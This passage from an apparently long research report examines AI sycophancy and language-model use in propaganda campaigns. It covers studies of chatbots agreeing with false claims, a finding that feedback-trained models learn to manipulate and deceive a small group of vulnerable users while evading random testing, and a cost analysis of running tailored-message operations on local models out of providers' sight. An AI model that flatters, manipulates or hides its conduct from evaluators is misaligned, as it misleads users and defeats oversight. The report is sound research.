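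Wei and colleagues trained the models further on simple statements whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. In one example, the user disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the correct response is to agree that it does. The training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on model size. Afterwards, the models sided with users on opinion questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. On the false sums, the larger models became almost perfectly accurate whatever the user said. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum, probably because it could not identify which training statements were true.

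Another approach is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest effective correction is a penalty on answers that agree with a false claim, just large enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing. In the example where that advantage is *β*, the penalty is also *β*, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 30%. They did not test this in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees only by omission.

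Sharma and colleagues got the Claude 2 reward model to select truthful answers more often just by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored. It still selected them much less often than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, so better judging could reduce sycophancy a lot. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer picked from 4,096 candidates was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with the ideal judge.

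Instructions alone can also greatly reduce agreement with the user. Hong and colleagues asked models to reason as a third person named Andrew instead of as a helpful assistant. In debates, the smallest Qwen model then held its position for 4.02 turns, up from 0.83 and close to the 4.90 of a model ten times larger. An operator whose small model keeps agreeing with its targets may therefore not need to pay for a larger one. The same instruction did not reliably help models correct false premises.

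A model that rarely changes its answer is not necessarily better. Yao and colleagues point out that a larger lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. They propose that a good model should keep an answer it is confident in when the user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when it was initially unsure. Each behavior appeared in some of the models they tested, but no model showed all three.

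## What happens when an agreeable model knows its reader

A model that produces propaganda can defer to the operator who ordered the text by writing a false claim without correcting it. It can also defer to the reader by confirming what the reader already believes, which can work against the operator.

Suppose the water-treatment plant would raise household bills by 3%, but the operator wants people to think it will double them. The operator runs a chatbot that poses as a local advice service, and a pensioner asks it about her bill. The right answer for the operator depends on what she already thinks:

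| The pensioner's view | Chatbot that defers to the operator | Chatbot that defers to her |
|---|---|---|
| Her bill will double | Confirms it | Confirms it |
| Her bill will barely rise | Argues that it will double | Agrees that it will barely rise |

An agreeable chatbot helps its operator only if the reader already believes the false claim, because it then makes her surer of it. Otherwise, it leaves her correct belief alone.

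She might also take the rumour to the assistant on her phone, which the operator does not control. If the assistant agreed with her, it would support the operator's claim without being instructed to. Such agreement is fairly rare for obvious falsehoods. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept insisting on the same false statement. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. A forecast about water bills is harder to check, so models may affirm political rumours more often.

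A chatbot's operator can give it a goal that users never see. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro such goals in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model or read cards slanted towards one answer. In some conversations the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while in others it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

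The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed between subjects and countries. It was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often. The team did not isolate the effect of agreeing with the user, so the experiments show that a model can serve a hidden operator but not whether agreement helps it do so.

### How a profile changes the answer

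Many assistants now keep notes about their users from past conversations. To test how such notes affect a model's agreement with its user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each written as if by one of 953 invented people. They gave the messages to 14 models, sometimes alone and sometimes after a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation or both.

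Placing the right person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models used the personal information in the profile.

Personal conversations without a profile raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from someone else. A conversation of the same length about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal talk may make a model more agreeable, whoever is talking.

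The profile also had less effect when it was further from the question. It added 3.87 points when the technical conversation came in between, and 1.82 when the person's own conversation did. The person's own conversation had probably already revealed much of what the profile contained.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real people instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The team then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a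 memory profile condensed from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

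The memory profile had a much larger effect than the history it came from in three of the five models. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the history did not. Conversations with no personal details also increased sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The Llama figures are less reliable because the team had to exclude many of the longer inputs, which made the model write nonsense.

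In this test, neither of the two models the team checked for this effect became more sycophantic with a better understanding of the student's personality. That seems to conflict with the finding that only the right person's profile raised agreement much. The questions probably explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit a particular person, so the matching profile was likely to be relevant. Here, the students' profiles usually had little to do with the conflicts, which were the same for everyone.

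Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversation history. Each student then rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanations matched their own views. Access to the history made no significant difference on average, but explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

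This is the most direct evidence that inferring more about a reader leads a model to mirror their politics more. If larger models infer opinions better, they may also mirror them more. But the researchers could not randomly assign how well a model understood someone, so students who revealed their politics may have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratings. An explanation can also match a reader's views without being false, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed those views.

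Neither study isolates the effect of model size, because the models also differed in their training.

### What agreement does to opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans to test how a chatbot that agrees with its users affects their political opinions. As Hedrih explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one given no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

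Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and thought them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. This combination is useful to an operator who wants to harden existing beliefs, because the reader may not notice the slant.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supported or challenged people with facts, while others simply agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that only praises the pensioner's judgement might therefore please her without making her much surer about her bill.

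*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar division from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. The experiment independently varied whether an AI search tool gave information for or against the system and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had encountered ranked-choice voting before, so agreeable propaganda may work best on unfamiliar issues.

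*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, offers a mathematical explanation of why one-sided facts are so effective. Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a bias in which evidence a person sees. Let *d* be a piece of evidence and *h\** the user's hypothesis. An unbiased source draws evidence from

*p*(*d* | true process),

which is how often each piece of evidence occurs in the real world. A sycophantic source draws it from

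*p*(*d* | *h\**),

which is how often it would occur if the user were right.

Suppose the pensioner thinks there is a 60% chance that her bill will double, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot gives her three supporting facts, and she considers each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Together, the facts multiply her odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes them 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. If she had also seen three equally strong facts against the claim, she would have stayed at 60%. The supporting facts can all be true, but she is mistaken to treat them as a fair sample of the evidence.

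If a user knows that the chatbot would have found three facts supporting her view whatever the truth was, those facts should not change her mind at all. So whether people expect sycophancy partly determines how much it distorts their opinions.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found evidence that people make some allowance for a chatbot's sycophancy. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, donations and support for public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

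The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The team had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence, but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

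The best explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. A propagandist's chatbot could leave both out, so the result is less reassuring about deliberate propaganda than about ordinary assistants.

These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Rathje and colleagues than they first appear. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the earlier study, where the changes came from chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree. In both studies, making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual moved people towards their original position compared with an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots did not drive people to extremes in either study.

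None of these experiments gave a chatbot a profile, measured the extra agreement it caused and then measured the effect on opinion. Researchers have measured the steps separately, so the combined effect is an inference. Suppose an answer that wrongly agrees leaves the reader 5 points further towards a false claim than a correction would. If a profile makes such answers 7 percentage points more common, it shifts the average reader by only

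0.07 × 5 = 0.35 points.

With a 21-point increase, the shift is about one point. The 5-point figure is invented, but the calculation shows why profiles could have a small effect even if sycophancy has a large effect on opinion.

### Trust and later influence

An agreeable chatbot could also help a propagandist by winning the reader's trust before trying to persuade them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first step. In three experiments, 2,405 Americans either imagined being in a conflict with another person or discussed one from their own lives, and read replies from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

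In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A 2025 preprint of the paper, by Cheng and colleagues, reports that people rated the sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality. In one of the later experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person did not protect them from its effects.

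The live test is fairly realistic because the sycophantic model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do. But the test had no group that thought about the conflict without AI, so part of the difference may come from the other model making people less sure of themselves, as disagreeable chatbots did in the political experiments.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. They either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or had no AI to talk to. Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic AI group than in the neutral one. Feeling understood appeared to explain this difference better than feeling more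 certain did.

However, people may like some validation but lose patience when there is too much of it. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. Cheng and Rathje instead compared a sycophantic model with one that challenged participants, who preferred the sycophantic model.

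The second part of the strategy, using trust to change someone's mind, has much weaker support. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery made critical information easier to accept and found none. In the UK conversation experiments, drawing out the other person's views first did worse than simply trying to persuade them. Neither study built up trust over weeks before introducing a political message, as a patient operator would, so the strategy may work over longer periods.

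### Whether preference training improves persuasion

Training a model on people's preferences can make it more agreeable, but not necessarily more persuasive. If the pensioner expects only a small rise in her bill, she may prefer an answer that agrees with her, while the operator would want the answer most likely to change her mind. Training that rewards agreeable answers could make the model worse at producing persuasive ones.

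Dalmiere and colleagues tested a form of preference training that targets persuasion directly. They took the small Llama model that they had already trained on persuasive arguments and gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim. In each pair, one argument had changed someone's rating in Anthropic's 2024 study by more than the other had. They trained the model to favour the more persuasive argument using identity preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

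The extra training had almost no measurable effect. Attitudes moved by 0.185 with it and 0.178 without it, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The earlier training on persuasive arguments had added 0.076. The spread of the results implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.046 to 0.059 for the extra gain. A second gain as large as the first is therefore unlikely, but a smaller, still useful one is possible.

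This particular training may also have failed because the model had little left to learn from the pairs, which came from the same data as the earlier training. The UK conversation experiments had more success with a reward model that predicted changes in opinion, especially when a small model wrote the replies. A reward for persuasion can work, but the quality of the data and the way the model uses the reward probably matter.

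None of this tests ordinary preference training. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, argue that such training makes models more persuasive by teaching them to copy human ways of building rapport. They had three older models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, reply to posts on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and compared the replies with comments that had changed the poster's mind.

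Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases like the one in the paper's title. Among the successful human comments, trust was the second least common of the nine social signals the researchers measured. Yet in 83% of cases, crowdworkers judged the models' arguments more likely to change the poster's mind.

This is weak evidence that preference training improves persuasion. The crowdworkers predicted how the posters would react, but the posters never saw the models' replies. The comparison also did not include the same models before preference training, so it cannot show where the expressions of trust came from. People who had persuaded someone rarely used such expressions, which is another reason to doubt that they make arguments persuasive.

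### Learning which users are susceptible

A model trained on user feedback may learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

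A small example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose honest answers get an average rating of 0.5 from everyone, while manipulative answers get 1 from vulnerable users and −1 from the rest. Manipulating everyone produces an average rating of

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96,

so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users produces

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51,

slightly more than the 0.50 from being honest with everyone. If the model can recognise vulnerable users from what they write, training therefore favours a separate policy for them.

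Such a policy is also hard to detect. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a tester who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. Average safety scores could be almost perfect even if the model treated this small group badly.

More recent evidence suggests that ordinary models already respond differently to people who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average when the user's message signalled little openness to other views, and 14.0% of the time when it signalled a lot. The models had no profile in this condition, so they were responding to the message alone.

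Preference data may contribute to this. In the choices the team analysed, people preferred validating answers more strongly when the user seemed less open to disagreement. But the team did not train models on those choices, so their link to the models' behaviour is an inference. Agreeing with a stubborn user is much less serious than the deliberate targeting in the simulations.

The people most affected by agreement may be yet another group. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing choices less among people who used AI less than once a week. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. A model might be able to infer either trait, but these studies did not test whether training on real users' feedback teaches a model to exploit these traits.

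Another problem is that readers' ratings measure satisfaction rather than persuasion. A chatbot trained on them would learn whom to flatter, which could help an operator keep supporters loyal. To learn whom it could convert, it would need data on how readers' opinions changed, and covert operators rarely have a way to ask.

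## How known influence campaigns have used language models

Besides text, an influence operation needs information about its audience, knowledge of how readers react, accounts or websites to publish from, a way to reach people, and some means of catching mistakes. A better language model helps with some of these much more than others.

### The parts of an operation

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians, which gave OpenAI a rare view of a whole operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports claimed 300 operators in one province and thousands of accounts across Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI could not confirm most of this, but it found real posts that matched some of the campaigns.

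Tailoring propaganda to a group takes little data. A website for American conservatives, for example, can be written from a list of topics they follow. Tailoring it to individuals requires a profile of each person and a private way to reach them, such as direct messages, targeted adverts or a chatbot, because a public post written for one person goes to everyone who follows the account.

Influence campaigns have trouble keeping their accounts online. In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user said platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found what was probably left of the campaign, including a YouTube channel whose videos had at most four views each.

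Distribution can matter far more than wording. A user linked to the Russian outlet Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, so this was not a controlled test, but tweets from one prompt are unlikely to differ enough in quality to explain a 2,600-fold gap in views.

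Checking the text includes looking for signs that a machine wrote it. OpenAI found an article by another operation on a Ghanaian news site. Someone had removed the long dashes, probably to hide the article's origin, and left a garbled sentence.

The feedback operators get is mostly views, shares and comments. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Operators can see from these counts what spreads, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

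### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news site until December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. It published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, among many ordinary news articles that made the site look genuine. At first it copied those articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From 20 September 2023, it used a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

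In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch to compare the operation with and without AI. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. One included a note that OpenAI's "GPT-3 language model" had generated it. Models are often wrong about their own version, so the site may have used a later one.

Other notes left in the articles reveal parts of the instructions. One said that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and put Democrats in a negative light. The operators also had AI score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. They tailored the articles to a partisan audience as a group, and nothing in the leaked notes suggests that they tailored them to individuals.

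After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues conclude that it also covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure is the average mix of topics within each article, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but a site could raise this figure by publishing more rambling articles on the same subjects. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. When the site only copied articles, it needed ones that already had the right slant, but a model let it add the slant to mainstream news or translate a Russian report.

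To measure persuasion, the team showed each of 880 Americans an article about the war in Ukraine, chosen from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Articles from both periods made people agree more with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and people found the site equally credible whether they read an older or a newer article.

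AI therefore let this operation produce more text that was about as persuasive as before. The survey doesn't show whether the slant helped, because the participants were a cross-section of Americans and nobody read an unslanted version. The older articles came from established partisan outlets, so they were a fairly demanding comparison for a 2023 model.

The site's biggest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The AI-written news around it probably helped the site look real, but the survey did not measure how much that mattered.

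### Models on the operators' own machines

DCWeekly is linked to a larger network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Recorded Future (2024) names John Mark Dougan, an American based in Moscow, as the site's reported owner. Dougan has denied that his later websites were part of a Russian operation. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the network set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Most posed as local news outlets, and others posed as political parties or fact-checkers.

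By then, the operators had probably stopped relying on Western AI services. Recorded Future thinks they use an "uncensored" version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, altered so that it rarely refuses requests. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

The evidence for this particular model is indirect. Dougan has spoken about using an uncensored Llama model, and a television interview showed code for running models locally. One article also contained a note that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023, which is close to but not the same as Llama 3's official cutoff of March 2023. Recorded Future settled on two candidates partly because they were the most popular downloads of this kind.

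Dougan cited political bias in Western models as his motive. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that these models were poor at amplifying Russian news, and he said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train on.

The move may have lowered the quality of the network's articles. Recorded Future found articles on the network's websites that contained requests for clearer instructions or statements that the model could not visit web pages. The company suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. But DCWeekly published similar errors when it used OpenAI's model, so careless checking is probably at least as important a cause.

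CopyCop tailors its content to groups. The Next Web's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024) describes how CopyCop rewrote news to suit particular audiences and political biases. It has since added websites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and one for supporters of Alberta's independence from Canada.

The AI-written articles seem to attract few readers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (June 2024) reported little to no amplification of them on social media. Of 35 new American websites the company found in 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received a mention on social media. CopyCop uses the language model mostly to write the articles that surround its forged documents, fake whistleblowers and deepfake videos. Recorded Future still rates the network's impact as significant, because pro-Russian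 influencers spread that fabricated material.

### Plans, sales pitches and observed use

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is the case closest to the original worry about individual tailoring. Researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised leaked company documents in August 2025, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covered the leak. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and has AI personas write messages to suit each target. They reportedly name DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, as one component, and include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy has denied building such profiling tools or a network of fake accounts.

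The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell and what data it collected. But a profile of a senator doesn't show that the senator ever received a message. The researchers have linked the company to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but nobody has publicly matched individual profiles to tailored messages and measured the result.

Operators can pitch much larger campaigns than they carry out. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched the proposals. The Chinese user's claim that police teams had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 is also unconfirmed.

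Investigators have observed more ordinary uses. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign in which operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese video game, then an article claiming that the game faced a widespread backlash. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to invent Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. This is closer to targeting an individual, though the aim was to encourage someone who already agreed. The accounts also used ChatGPT to write work reports and code to automate logins.

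### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, depended on invented people and institutions. The Russian one ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. They did real research, and much of what the centre published appeared to be written by them rather than by AI.

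ChatGPT played a smaller part in this campaign than the headlines suggest. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes how the operators used it to make fake leaked documents and to update their bosses. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. A larger model might have improved the forgeries, but it could hardly have replaced the unwitting staff who made the centre look genuine.

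The Iranian operators posed as seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also had ChatGPT write social media comments, which drew little attention. Unlike the comments, the articles could benefit from the readership and credibility of the outlets that ran them. The operators used the personas to win over editors, and published reports give little sign that they tailored messages to individual readers.

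OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, where a 4 means that a campaign has reached mainstream media. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, calls them the first high-impact campaigns the company has reported. But in February OpenAI had already given a low 4 to a Russia-linked operation that placed articles written by ChatGPT on African news sites under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a high score is not evidence that a campaign changed opinions.

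Elaborate fronts can also fail to attract an audience. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian-run "expert community" with misattributed academic papers and its own index of national sovereignty. The community seems to have reached relatively few people.

### The cost of 100,000 tailored messages

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 tailored messages of 200 words. For each message, the model reads perhaps 500 tokens of instructions and audience description and writes about 267 tokens. Prices vary and change often, so the table assumes round numbers. The small open-weight model costs $0.10 per million tokens, read or written. The frontier model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A person checking the messages earns $10 an hour and reads one message a minute.

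| | Small open-weight model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 100,000 drafts | $8 | $900 |
| Checking every draft | $16,700 | $16,700 |
| Total | $16,700 | $17,600 |
| Usable drafts (assumed) | 80% | 90% |
| Cost per 100,000 usable messages | $20,800 | $19,500 |

The frontier model costs more than 100 times as much to run, but this hardly matters if a person reads every draft. If 80% of the small model's drafts are usable, the frontier model is cheaper overall when more than about 84% of its drafts are. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message, generation costs another $2,500 and the break-even point rises to 96%.

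An operator who checks only one draft in a hundred spends about $175 with the small model or $1,080 with the frontier model. A state could easily afford either. Mistakes on CopyCop's websites suggest that at least some operators do very little checking.

Both models are far cheaper than human writers, who would cost about $167,000 at the same wage and ten minutes per message. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height. At that pace, 100,000 pieces would take about two years. The comparison is rough because many of those pieces were images or whole fake personas.

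These figures exclude the cost of profiles, accounts and distribution. Even with full checking, 100,000 messages from either model would use only about 3% of the $600,000 budget in the Rybar proposal.

### What a provider can see

Price is therefore a weak reason to choose a small model, and secrecy is a better one. Olejnik argues that a covert operation can't safely depend on another company's servers, because the company might discover the operation's aims and targets or cut off its access. If the operator runs the model on its own machine, the developer can't see how it is used, withdraw it or change its behaviour halfway through a campaign. The operator can also retrain it, and in the UK conversation experiments a reward model made an 8-billion-parameter model much more persuasive.

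Many operators take the risk anyway. The provider can then see their prompts, the model's answers and the pattern of use, and it can refuse requests, ban accounts and publish what it finds. Operators can reveal more by using a model for office work than by using it to write propaganda. For example, the Chinese user's status reports described campaigns whose content OpenAI's models had apparently not written.

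But a provider sees only what passes through its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. Even in the Rybar case, where ChatGPT wrote the comments, OpenAI could not tell how they reached the accounts that posted them. Refusing a request also does not necessarily stop an operation, as the Takaichi campaign shows.

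The public record is skewed towards operators who used a monitored service or published their model's mistakes. A careful operator with a local model would leave much less evidence. So the lack of documented campaigns that tailor messages to individuals is only moderate evidence that nobody runs them, especially as private messages are harder for outsiders to find than websites.

### What a compute threshold misses

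The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is far above what this kind of work requires. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³

operations. The threshold is 13 times higher.

The larger models that the Chinese user mentioned also fall below it. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1's base model, counting only the parameters active for each token, and about 8 × 10²⁴ for the largest open-weight Qwen2.5. Retraining a model for propaganda barely changes the total. For Llama-3.1-8B, another 100 million tokens would add less than a hundred-thousandth.

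The EU did not design the threshold to stop propaganda, and the duties it triggers fall on a model's developer, not on people who download the model. Lowering the threshold enough to cover Llama-3.1-8B would also cover many ordinary models, and would not affect copies people already have.

In Macko's ten-language test, Gemma-3-4B tailored text best outside English, though it is half the size of Llama-3.1-8B and took even less compute to train. A size-based rule would be more useful if propagandists needed very large models for some tasks, such as writing in less common languages.

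## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to public life

Records of real campaigns rarely show whether anyone changed their mind. Experiments can show this, but they usually pay participants for their attention. Two studies from 2026 suggest how much this matters. In one, AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters, while in the other, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely changed its users' opinions.

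### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The team didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt from the earlier UK conversation experiments.

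The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to experts. The "selected laypeople" had performed best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

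| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive on all ten issues. In coaching, debaters practised against the AI and read its instructions. They also saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching made them about one point more persuasive, but the gain was not statistically significant.

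### Limiting the AI's speed and length

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the team ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The team therefore reset the target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next target is

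(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, its target for the second half would be 41, which brings the overall average back to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The test changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

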